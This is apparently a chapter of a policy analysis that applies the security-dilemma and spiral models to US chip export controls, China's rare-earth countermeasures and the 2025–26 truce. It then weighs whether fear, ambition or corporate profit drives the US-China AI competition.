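A government that fears a rival's lead in AI can stop selling the rival what it needs, which is slower but less dangerous than attacking. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. China has responded by restricting sales of rare earths and other minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and missiles.

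These measures have dates and official explanations, so they allow a better test of the spiral model than most other parts of the AI competition. If the model is right, each government should call its own controls protective and the other's hostile, and should respond to the other's controls with steps it would not otherwise have taken. Loosening the controls should then calm the dispute. The deterrence model predicts that China would pursue the same goals anyway, that firmness would restrain it, and that concessions would lead it to ask for more.

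### What China had started before 2022

In 2014 the Chinese government set up a national fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, published the next year, set a goal of producing 70 percent of core components and materials at home by 2025. Huawei launched the Ascend 910, a chip for training AI models, in August 2019. By the summer of 2022 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was shipping chips only a few years behind the best that Taiwan could make.

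All of this came before the controls of October 2022, but some of it was a response to earlier American measures. In 2018 the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American parts over sanctions violations, which nearly put it out of business. In 2019 and 2020 it restricted sales to Huawei, including sales of chips that foreign factories made with American tools. Both cases gave Chinese leaders a practical reason to want their own supply. Made in China 2025 had in turn alarmed American officials. Who reacted to whom depends on the starting date, a difficulty Jervis also found in the Cuban missile crisis.

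### Quicker and harsher replies, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The bureau said that China could use them to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason, saying that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

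The Chinese foreign ministry replied that the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. Sullivan's explanation made that accusation easy to defend, because a country worried only about weapons would not need the largest possible lead in a technology that shops and hospitals also use.

The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, because large models are trained on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with versions for China that computed just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rule and stopped those sales.

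| American or allied step | What the acting government said it feared | China's next step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: US limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Weapons, faster military decisions, human rights abuses | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | Two months |
| June 2023: Dutch limits on advanced chipmaking machines | Military use of advanced chips | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium | Three days |
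| October 2023: US limits on the chips Nvidia redesigned for China | Ways around the 2022 rule, military AI | Licences for exports of graphite | Three days |
| December 2024: US limits on fast memory chips and on sales to 140 more firms | Chinese production of advanced chips for military AI | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | One day |

After American pressure, the Dutch government restricted exports by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. China's early mineral controls covered gallium and germanium, whose uses include radar, fibre-optic cables and night-vision equipment. China said that these controls protected national security and were not aimed at any country. Its 2024 ban on mineral exports named the United States and also stopped sales of goods with military uses to American military buyers. American officials said that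 the ban showed why the United States had to depend less on Chinese supplies. Chinese officials had already reached a similar conclusion about American chips.

The timing is good evidence that China was responding to American steps. But export bans take time to draft, so China must have prepared its measures in advance, and it had passed a general export control law in 2020. The American steps seem to have determined when China used its power over minerals, but they do not fully explain why it had prepared to use it.

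### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration dropped it in May after American companies and allies protested, without any concession from China.

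China began to require licences for several rare earths in April 2025. It announced the requirement two days after President Trump imposed sweeping tariffs, which are the more likely trigger, although *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes it as retaliation for the chip controls. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, giving China a much faster way to exert pressure than building its own chips.

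The clearest spiral of escalation in the dispute came that autumn. At the end of September the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, because it feared blacklisted firms were buying restricted goods through subsidiaries. Ten days later China widened its rare-earth controls. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to sell some goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and China would review case by case any use in advanced chips or in AI with potential military applications. China's commerce ministry pointed to the new American restrictions since talks in September. American officials called the Chinese rules an attempt to seize control of global supply chains, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

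The two presidents then agreed to a truce at a meeting in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China suspended its October rare-earth controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In November 2026 both governments extended parts of the truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the American deadline to 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported the matching Chinese step on the same day.

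Mutual fear explains the dispute's escalation better than it explains the truce. Neither country trusted the other more, but each had learned that the other could stop its factories. The truce resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side holds back because the other can retaliate quickly. Both governments suspended their measures without abolishing them, so either can still reimpose them.

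### The chips that China turned away

The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, citing a risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government reversed itself. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

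Two weeks later China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden back doors. The worry had some basis, since American lawmakers had proposed building location tracking into exported chips. According to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say*, China then quietly blocked H20 sales, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

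In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25 percent surcharge. Trump said President Xi had responded favourably, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Under the new policy, a chip's shipments to China could not exceed half its shipments to American customers, and buyers had to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

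Chinese customs officers stopped the H200 at the border that same week. For months afterwards, each government held up sales that the other had approved. China licensed some purchases in late January, but by early February an American security review was delaying the exports, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026). By May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that no chips had shipped. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the quantity delivered was "trivial", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

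Chinese companies ordered more than two million of the Nvidia chips, nearly three times the company's stock, according to Tech Newsday. The Chinese government resisted the purchases and relented only in part. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who saw limited imports as a way to ease a shortage of chips for training while domestic manufacturers caught up. Companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

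By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, although the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. According to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), Beijing wanted the companies to keep the chips outside mainland China to support domestic chipmakers.

This policy denied Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. By Huxiu's estimate, DeepSeek has less computing power than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would provide. A B300 does roughly two and a half times as much training arithmetic as an H200, so 100,000 H200s would be worth about 40,000 B300s. A company of DeepSeek's size could have increased its computing power by 80 percent or more with one full allowance. A government that gives up that much probably places real value on independence from American suppliers, whether for safety or for advantage.

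### The curbs of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip can still rent time on one in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that from 2023 the United States required a licence to send such chips to Chinese-owned firms abroad. But a data centre in Malaysia that was not Chinese-owned could buy the chips and let Chinese customers use them over the internet.

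On 16 November 2026 the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before supplying these chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Data centres that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

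The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach the limit, based on Nvidia's published specifications, and the 10,000 that ByteDance received would total about thirteen times the limit.

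The bureau said it feared that Chinese companies would train models able to support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave a broader reason in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race. Officials had also cited both military danger and staying ahead in 2022.

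China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the understanding between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet a week later the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. A Chinese trade researcher described the extension as a sign of goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China had imposed that ban in 2024, within a day of a new American rule, but this time retaliation would have put a truce at risk.

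Domestic events strongly influenced the American decision. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had resigned days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities are investigating over the suspected diversion of chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). Concern about China's reaction may have delayed those restrictions before a domestic scandal hastened this decision. The spiral model does not capture this domestic influence because it treats each state as one actor watching the other.

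Beijing had asked Chinese companies to keep their H200s abroad, and the new rule also makes that harder. Both governments are now pushing these companies towards Chinese chips, Washington to deny them American computing power and Beijing to build a domestic industry.

### What the controls have done so far

The available figures cover different years and chips of different strength, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

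| Measure | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August 2026 | About 20,000 |
| Chips that smugglers took into China in 2024 (central estimate) | 140,000 |
| Huawei's AI chips in 2025 (Kessler's upper limit) | 200,000 |
| H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by January 2026 | More than 2 million |
| Computing power of one leading American laboratory | Equal to 1.8 million B300s |

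The controls have limited China's legal access to computing power. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about one H200 chip for every hundred that Chinese companies ordered, though Beijing is responsible for part of that gap.

Smuggling has offset some of the loss. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* carried a headline linking a former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At about $27,000 a chip, the price Tech Newsday gives for an H200, that would be around 260,000 chips. If either figure is roughly right, smugglers and middlemen have supplied far more American chips than the licensed H200 trade.

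Domestic chip output is growing from a low base. In August, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese chips had already cornered the home market. But that market has lost its main foreign supplier, so Chinese chips could dominate it and still fall short of demand. A Shanghai export-control lawyer told Feng that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they need more steps to make each chip and lose more chips to defects. Some of the early output also contained foreign parts. In 2024 analysts found that a Huawei AI processor contained a part from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which the controls should have prevented.

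The effect on AI models is harder to measure. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous in the winter of 2024–25 on about 2,000 H800s, a chip Nvidia had redesigned to comply with the 2022 limits. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said a few months earlier that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been. Leading Chinese models are only months behind American ones, a shorter lag than one would expect from the large gap in computing power. Distillation, published research, rented chips and efficient engineering have probably made up much of the difference.

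That may not last, because laboratories with more chips can also use more AI systems for research. The American lead widened this autumn, and Ahmed names export controls as one cause of the Chinese lag. But American pressure on distillation increased in the same period, so the controls may explain only part of the change.

### Did the controls hold China back or push it forward?

Critics of the controls argue that they confirmed Chinese fears and sped up the self-reliance they were meant to prevent. The best evidence for this is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers orders from domestic AI companies. Before 2022 these companies had little reason to buy from Huawei when they could buy a better chip from Nvidia. The government could pay for factories, but chipmakers also improve by filling large orders and fixing what their customers complain about. Public money followed too, with the national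 chip fund raising another 344 billion yuan in May 2024, about as much as in its first two rounds combined.

Chinese state media make the same argument. Global Times advertised a commentary headlined "Higher walls, stronger innovation" beside its article *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). This is weak evidence, because a government that wants the controls lifted has good reason to say they do not work.

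Supporters reply that China would have competed anyway and that the controls preserved a lead the United States needs. As evidence that China would have competed anyway, they can cite its 2014 chip fund, its 2015 targets and Huawei's 2019 chip. Chinese buyers' orders for two million H200s suggest that domestic substitutes are still not good enough, and Beijing's decision to let some in suggests that it agrees. Whether the United States needs the lead depends on how dangerous it would be to fall behind.

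Both arguments can be right, but about different years. Suppose that without controls, China would import 100 units of computing power a year and make 10, and its own output would grow 20 percent a year. With controls, it would import only 20 units, but its own output would grow 60 percent a year because local chipmakers would have more customers and more money.

| Years after the controls begin | Yearly supply without controls | Yearly supply with controls |
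|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 30 |
| 3 | 117 | 61 |
| 5 | 125 | 125 |
| 7 | 136 | 288 |

In this example, the controls reduce China's yearly supply for five years and increase it after that. They would help the United States if the competition were decided within the next five years, and hurt it if the competition lasted much longer. The result depends on the two growth rates, and nobody knows how fast China's supply would have grown without the controls. The limits on chipmaking machines are meant to prevent the faster rate. If they held growth to 30 percent a year, supply with controls would still be only about 83 after seven years.

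China wanted its own chip industry before the 2022 export controls, but the evidence indicates that the controls made this goal more urgent and easier to achieve. So far, China has also lost more computing power because of the controls than its own factories have replaced.

### Withholding chips and building weapons

Export controls differ from the weapons in the classic security dilemma because their purpose is to harm the rival. A navy protects its owner's shipping, and the danger to others is a side effect. Refusing to sell chips adds nothing to American strength and reduces American companies' sales. It makes the United States safer only by making China weaker than it would otherwise be. Britain could tell Germany that its fleet protected trade, but American officials cannot justify the chip controls except as a way to hold back Chinese AI.

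A chip ban is also less threatening because it can't be used to invade a country. But it may give the target a reason to act before its supplies run out. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japanese leaders had less than two years' supply, and they chose to attack while they could still fight. China faces no such deadline because its existing chips will work for years and it can make more.

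China has responded to US export controls on chips by making its own and by withholding goods the United States needs, and Chinese companies have bought smuggled chips. All three weaken the controls. Unlike missiles, which can deter without being used, export controls lose force the longer they last, because the target learns to do without the goods.

If the controls secure a US lead in chips, they should make restraint less risky for the United States, but they make it riskier for China, which would start from behind if an agreement broke down. Joint restraint requires both countries to be confident enough to accept the risk.

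The loosening of controls on the H20 and H200 creates problems for both readings of the dispute. If American controls were the main reason for China's drive for self-reliance, an offer of better chips should have slowed it, and it did not. Those who blame the controls can answer that the offer did little to reassure China. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, released it in July and approved a much stronger chip in December, so Chinese planners could expect it to tighten controls again. Lutnick had also said publicly that the sales were meant to make China dependent. A steady supply under a long-term contract would have been a better test, but under anarchy no American president can bind the next one to it.

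Supporters of the controls have to explain why the United States restricted one chip for fear of a Chinese supercomputer, then sold China another about six times as powerful eight months later. One answer is that sales would protect the American lead by keeping Huawei short of customers. That is a reasonable strategy, but it implies that the earlier ban was helping Huawei. The surcharge of a quarter of the price also made the stated fear less credible in Beijing, because a government does not usually take money to let a rival have something it considers a grave military danger. China's behavior did not fit the deterrence model either, since a greedy state should have taken the chips and asked for better ones.

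The security dilemma therefore describes well how each government has interpreted the other's controls, and it explains the escalation of autumn 2025. It explains less about the pace of the competition, because China's plans predate the controls and American policy has also responded to scandals and sales. Lifting the controls would not restore China's dependence of 2022, because Chinese engineers would still know how to make AI chips. This is an important difference from an arms race, in which two countries can dismantle missiles and return to something like their earlier position.

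## Fear, ambition or profit: what drives the competition

A security dilemma can explain the AI competition only to the extent that fear drives it, and there are two other explanations. One or both governments may want to dominate whether or not they feel safe. Or companies may be competing for customers and investors while presenting their own race as the country's. American chip policy has responded to sales and scandals at home as well as to fear of China.

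### The spending test

The phrase "AI arms race" was already common when the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that no such race existed. Scharre used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Military spending normally grows by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, according to Wallace, at least two countries of roughly comparable strength raise their spending by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 20 or 25. They must also be responding to each other rather than to domestic pressures unrelated to the rivalry.

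American military AI clearly failed this test. One estimate put spending on it at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Companies were investing far more, but mostly in products other than weapons.

Scharre thought "security dilemma" was a better description, because a country may feel forced to automate military decisions once its rivals do. Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, had asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than humans could, but less well. Stock markets have a similar problem with high-speed trading programs, which can cause sudden crashes. Regulators can temporarily halt all trading, but no one has the power to make states pause in the same way.

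Scharre also feared that haste would lead armed forces to use AI before they had tested it properly, and gave the V-22 Osprey aircraft as an example. Under time pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline. Armed forces can skip tests for reasons other than fear of an enemy.

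The sums are much larger now. The table compares the 2020 estimate with the Pentagon's budget request for 2027.

| American military spending | Amount | Share of the defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, 2020 (estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| AI and joint command and control, 2027 (request) | $58.5 billion | 3.9% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2026 | $0.2 billion | 0.02% |
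| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027 (request) | $54.6 billion | 3.6% |

The figure of $58.5 billion comes from the trade publication MeriTalk and includes $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" to be built over several years. It also covers command systems that are not AI, so the comparison with 2020 is rough. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator, the Pentagon's earlier plan for thousands of cheap drones. The group's budget would grow more than 240-fold in one year.

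The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion in all, 42 percent more than its 2026 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is far above Wallace's threshold. But DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion of the request depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills. The remaining $1.15 trillion would be only about 9 percent above the 2026 total, and less after inflation. The money for autonomous weapons is especially uncertain because only $1 billion of it is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

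The United States would pass the spending test if Congress approved the whole request, but an arms race also needs a second country to pass it. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025, which is fast but below the threshold, although many foreign analysts think China spends more than it reports.

Wallace's condition about motives is harder to check. Defense One (2026) describes Replicator as a strategic counter to China that was struggling by 2025, after criticism in Congress and without steady funding. When the Pentagon presented its much larger request in April 2026, acting comptroller Jules Hurst justified the drone funding by saying that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". That would be a reason to buy drones regardless of what China did.

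### How to tell the motives apart

As Jervis warned, behaviour alone rarely reveals a state's motives, so the most useful choices to examine are those where fear, ambition and profit would lead to different decisions.

| Situation | If fear is the main motive | If ambition is | If profit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival falls behind | The pressure to hurry eases somewhat | The leader tries to extend its lead | Little changes while customers keep paying |
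| The rival offers a limit that inspectors could check | The government is interested | It refuses unless the limit preserves its advantage | Companies lobby against any limit that costs them sales |
| A sale would earn money but strengthen the rival | The government blocks it | The government blocks it unless the sale creates dependence | Companies push for it |

Fear and ambition are the hardest two motives to tell apart. Offensive realists think only dominance reliably makes a state safe, so a frightened government that accepted their theory would behave much like an ambitious one. Scharre, drawing on Glaser, adds that a state can sometimes benefit from making a rival less secure, for example by gaining influence in a region. It may then choose to compete even though it knows the rival will respond.

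### What the United States wants

Rendall and colleagues quote the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme. The commission can only advise Congress, but some Biden administration officials thought along similar lines. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials became more worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Many people in Washington came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. A government that believes this has reason to race even if it only wants to be safe.

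The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for removing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, above all for the Defense Department. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology, not China's. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction".

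The commission and the White House were therefore describing different races. Losing the commission's race might leave a country at the winner's mercy, while losing the Action Plan's would leave it with a smaller share of the world market and less influence over technical standards, a serious loss but hardly a threat to its survival. The Action Plan fits ambition better than fear. It also fits profit, since American companies want that market share for themselves.

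American policy has changed little with the size of the American lead. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, David Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's AI rules, because the race was so close. In September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump replied that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). A government that cites China as a reason to hurry both when China is close and when it is behind is probably not guided mainly by China's actual progress. A government that feared a sudden breakthrough might still want to hurry in both cases, but Trump's advisers did not expect one.

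Some influential Americans would also use a lead in AI for more than protection. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a strategy, credited to a RAND draft, in which allied countries would build powerful AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. By Transformer's account, authoritarian countries would then have to either become democracies and share in AI's benefits or face a superior AI-equipped military. The strategy's aim is to change how other countries are governed, which would alarm the Chinese Communist Party even if the Party's own intentions were peaceful. Amodei does not speak for the government, and one can think that such a plan would leave the world better off.

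The best defence of seeking superiority comes from *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It examines AI's effects on warfare, state power, genetics and catastrophic risks, and finds little prospect of serious cooperation with China on any of them. It concludes that equality would be dangerous, because two equal powers that could not agree on rules would undercut each other's standards, and that the United States should therefore seek "decisive technical superiority". This concern for safety may be sincere, but it would be hard for Beijing to tell whether the United States wanted superiority for safety or for its own sake.

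American ambition could therefore produce fear in China. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes an America "bent on preserving tech primacy" and a cornered China that looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. That would be a spiral, but not a pure security dilemma, because only one side would act out of fear.

The Trump administration has not pursued dominance consistently either. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out that the administration released the Action Plan while it was deciding to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that the government has not settled on racing.

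### What China wants

American fear of losing to China dates from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Its more recent plans are mostly about using AI. The AI+ Initiative, its most detailed strategy, aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy grow and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

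Beijing's actions are better evidence of its motives than its plans are. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would need to do. Beijing also discouraged Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's H200 chips when the country could have had far more of them. If the government believed that superintelligence was near and that the first country to build it would dominate the others, it would probably have taken every chip it could get.

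But China's emphasis on applications may reflect its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says the strategy suits the country's strengths, such as a large industrial base and plenty of data from particular industries. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, so they would struggle to focus entirely on building ever-larger models. If their supply of chips grew quickly, the government might become more ambitious. A decision to concentrate the new chips in one or two large projects would be a much stronger sign of a race than any speech.

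Chinese interest in more powerful AI is growing. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 includes a cautiously worded commitment to "explore development paths" for AGI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Some of this talk is about danger. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), the government added loss of control to its AI safety framework in September 2026. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation. Officials who take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it might also want China to build it first.

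The strongest case that Beijing seeks dominance rests more on what China already does with AI than on its plans for AGI. CNAS argues that the Chinese state has created a large protected market for surveillance technology and sells it abroad through its Digital Silk Road, which helps other governments control their citizens. No American threat forces China to do this. China also claims Taiwan and might use military AI to take it. If these are its aims, reassurance would not change them, and the deterrence model would be a better guide than the spiral model.

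China's surveillance is weaker evidence of foreign ambition than its position on Taiwan. A ruling party afraid of its own people would want to watch them even if the United States did not exist, and a company that makes cameras will look for customers abroad. But Chinese leaders could want AI mainly for growth and safety and still be willing to use it to change Taiwan's status by force. The evidence does not support a single label for China, which seems fairly cautious about AGI and much less willing to accept the existing situation in the Taiwan Strait.

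### Companies that would race anyway

Companies spend much more on AI than armed forces do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that American companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centres, several times the Pentagon's request for AI and command systems. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI is about seven times the Pentagon's AI request for 2024, though Microsoft spread the money over several years. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including money from selling shares to the public.

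Investors expect a return, so American AI companies have reason to hurry whatever China does. Their closest competitors are also American. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold all ten top places in a ranking of models, any one of them that delays by two months will lose customers to the other two well before the United States loses its lead over China.

Profit and fear are easier to tell apart in chip sales, which earn money for American companies but strengthen China. Nvidia called the export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade association whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed tighter controls. Yet Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 warning that the United States was in an AI race with China. One would expect both positions from a company that disliked restrictions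 on business, but not from one worried mainly about Chinese strength. David Sacks offered a way to reconcile the two positions, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

The United States imposed chip controls in 2022 even though they reduced sales at its most valuable chip company, so profit cannot explain them. Transformer, drawing on reporting by Wired, traces the controls to officials with backgrounds in research institutes, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at Oxford on threats to human survival. Several of these officials seem to have sincerely believed that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Fear, or at least a wish for superiority, outweighed commercial interest in 2022, but sales counted for more once the Trump administration began to approve exports again.

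### China as an argument against regulation

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). His conclusion does not mean that Americans invented the competition over chips, products or military AI.

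*When the chips are down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, follows this up with many examples of companies citing China when they ask for money or fewer rules. One of the four based the Transformer article on this paper. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies.

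Defence suppliers made the same case to the Pentagon. Alexandr Wang, who then headed Scale AI and later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The warnings may have contributed, but the Pentagon also had its own reasons to want more AI.

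The argument has been most prominent in fights over regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on the Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

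The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban did not become law. Its supporters had warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a faster country can keep its lead, rules slow innovation considerably, and the lead is worth more to national security than the lost safety.

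Abiri argues against a lasting lead by noting that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, but that evidence is out of date because the gap widened again in 2026. Abiri's second point is that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. Much of the research behind this point concerns pollution rather than AI, so it shows that rules don't always slow an industry but leaves open whether AI rules would. The third point is the strongest. A country without safety rules may be the first to build models that help terrorists make biological weapons, or that their own developers cannot control, and a lead over China would not protect it from either danger.

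Opponents of regulation also tend to assume that China will keep developing AI without restraint, and they have some evidence. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent. But Chinese officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, and several leading Chinese companies have begun to publish safety tests. An American rule requiring similar tests would not obviously give China an advantage.

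### Why a self-interested warning can still be true

People who profit from a warning may still be right. British arms makers gained from rearmament in the late 1930s, but Nazi Germany was preparing for war. Transformer accepts that some who promote the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for research institutes and fellowships that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AGI.

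When companies have a conflict of interest, their claims should be checked against independent evidence. Such evidence supports some of what AI companies say about China. China does want to lead in AI, its army is developing autonomous weapons, and its best models are only months behind American ones. There is much less independent support for the claim that Beijing is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues compare this claim to past cases in which groups with special access to information and a stake in tough policies exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies fit that description well, because officials often depend on them to explain what the technology can do.

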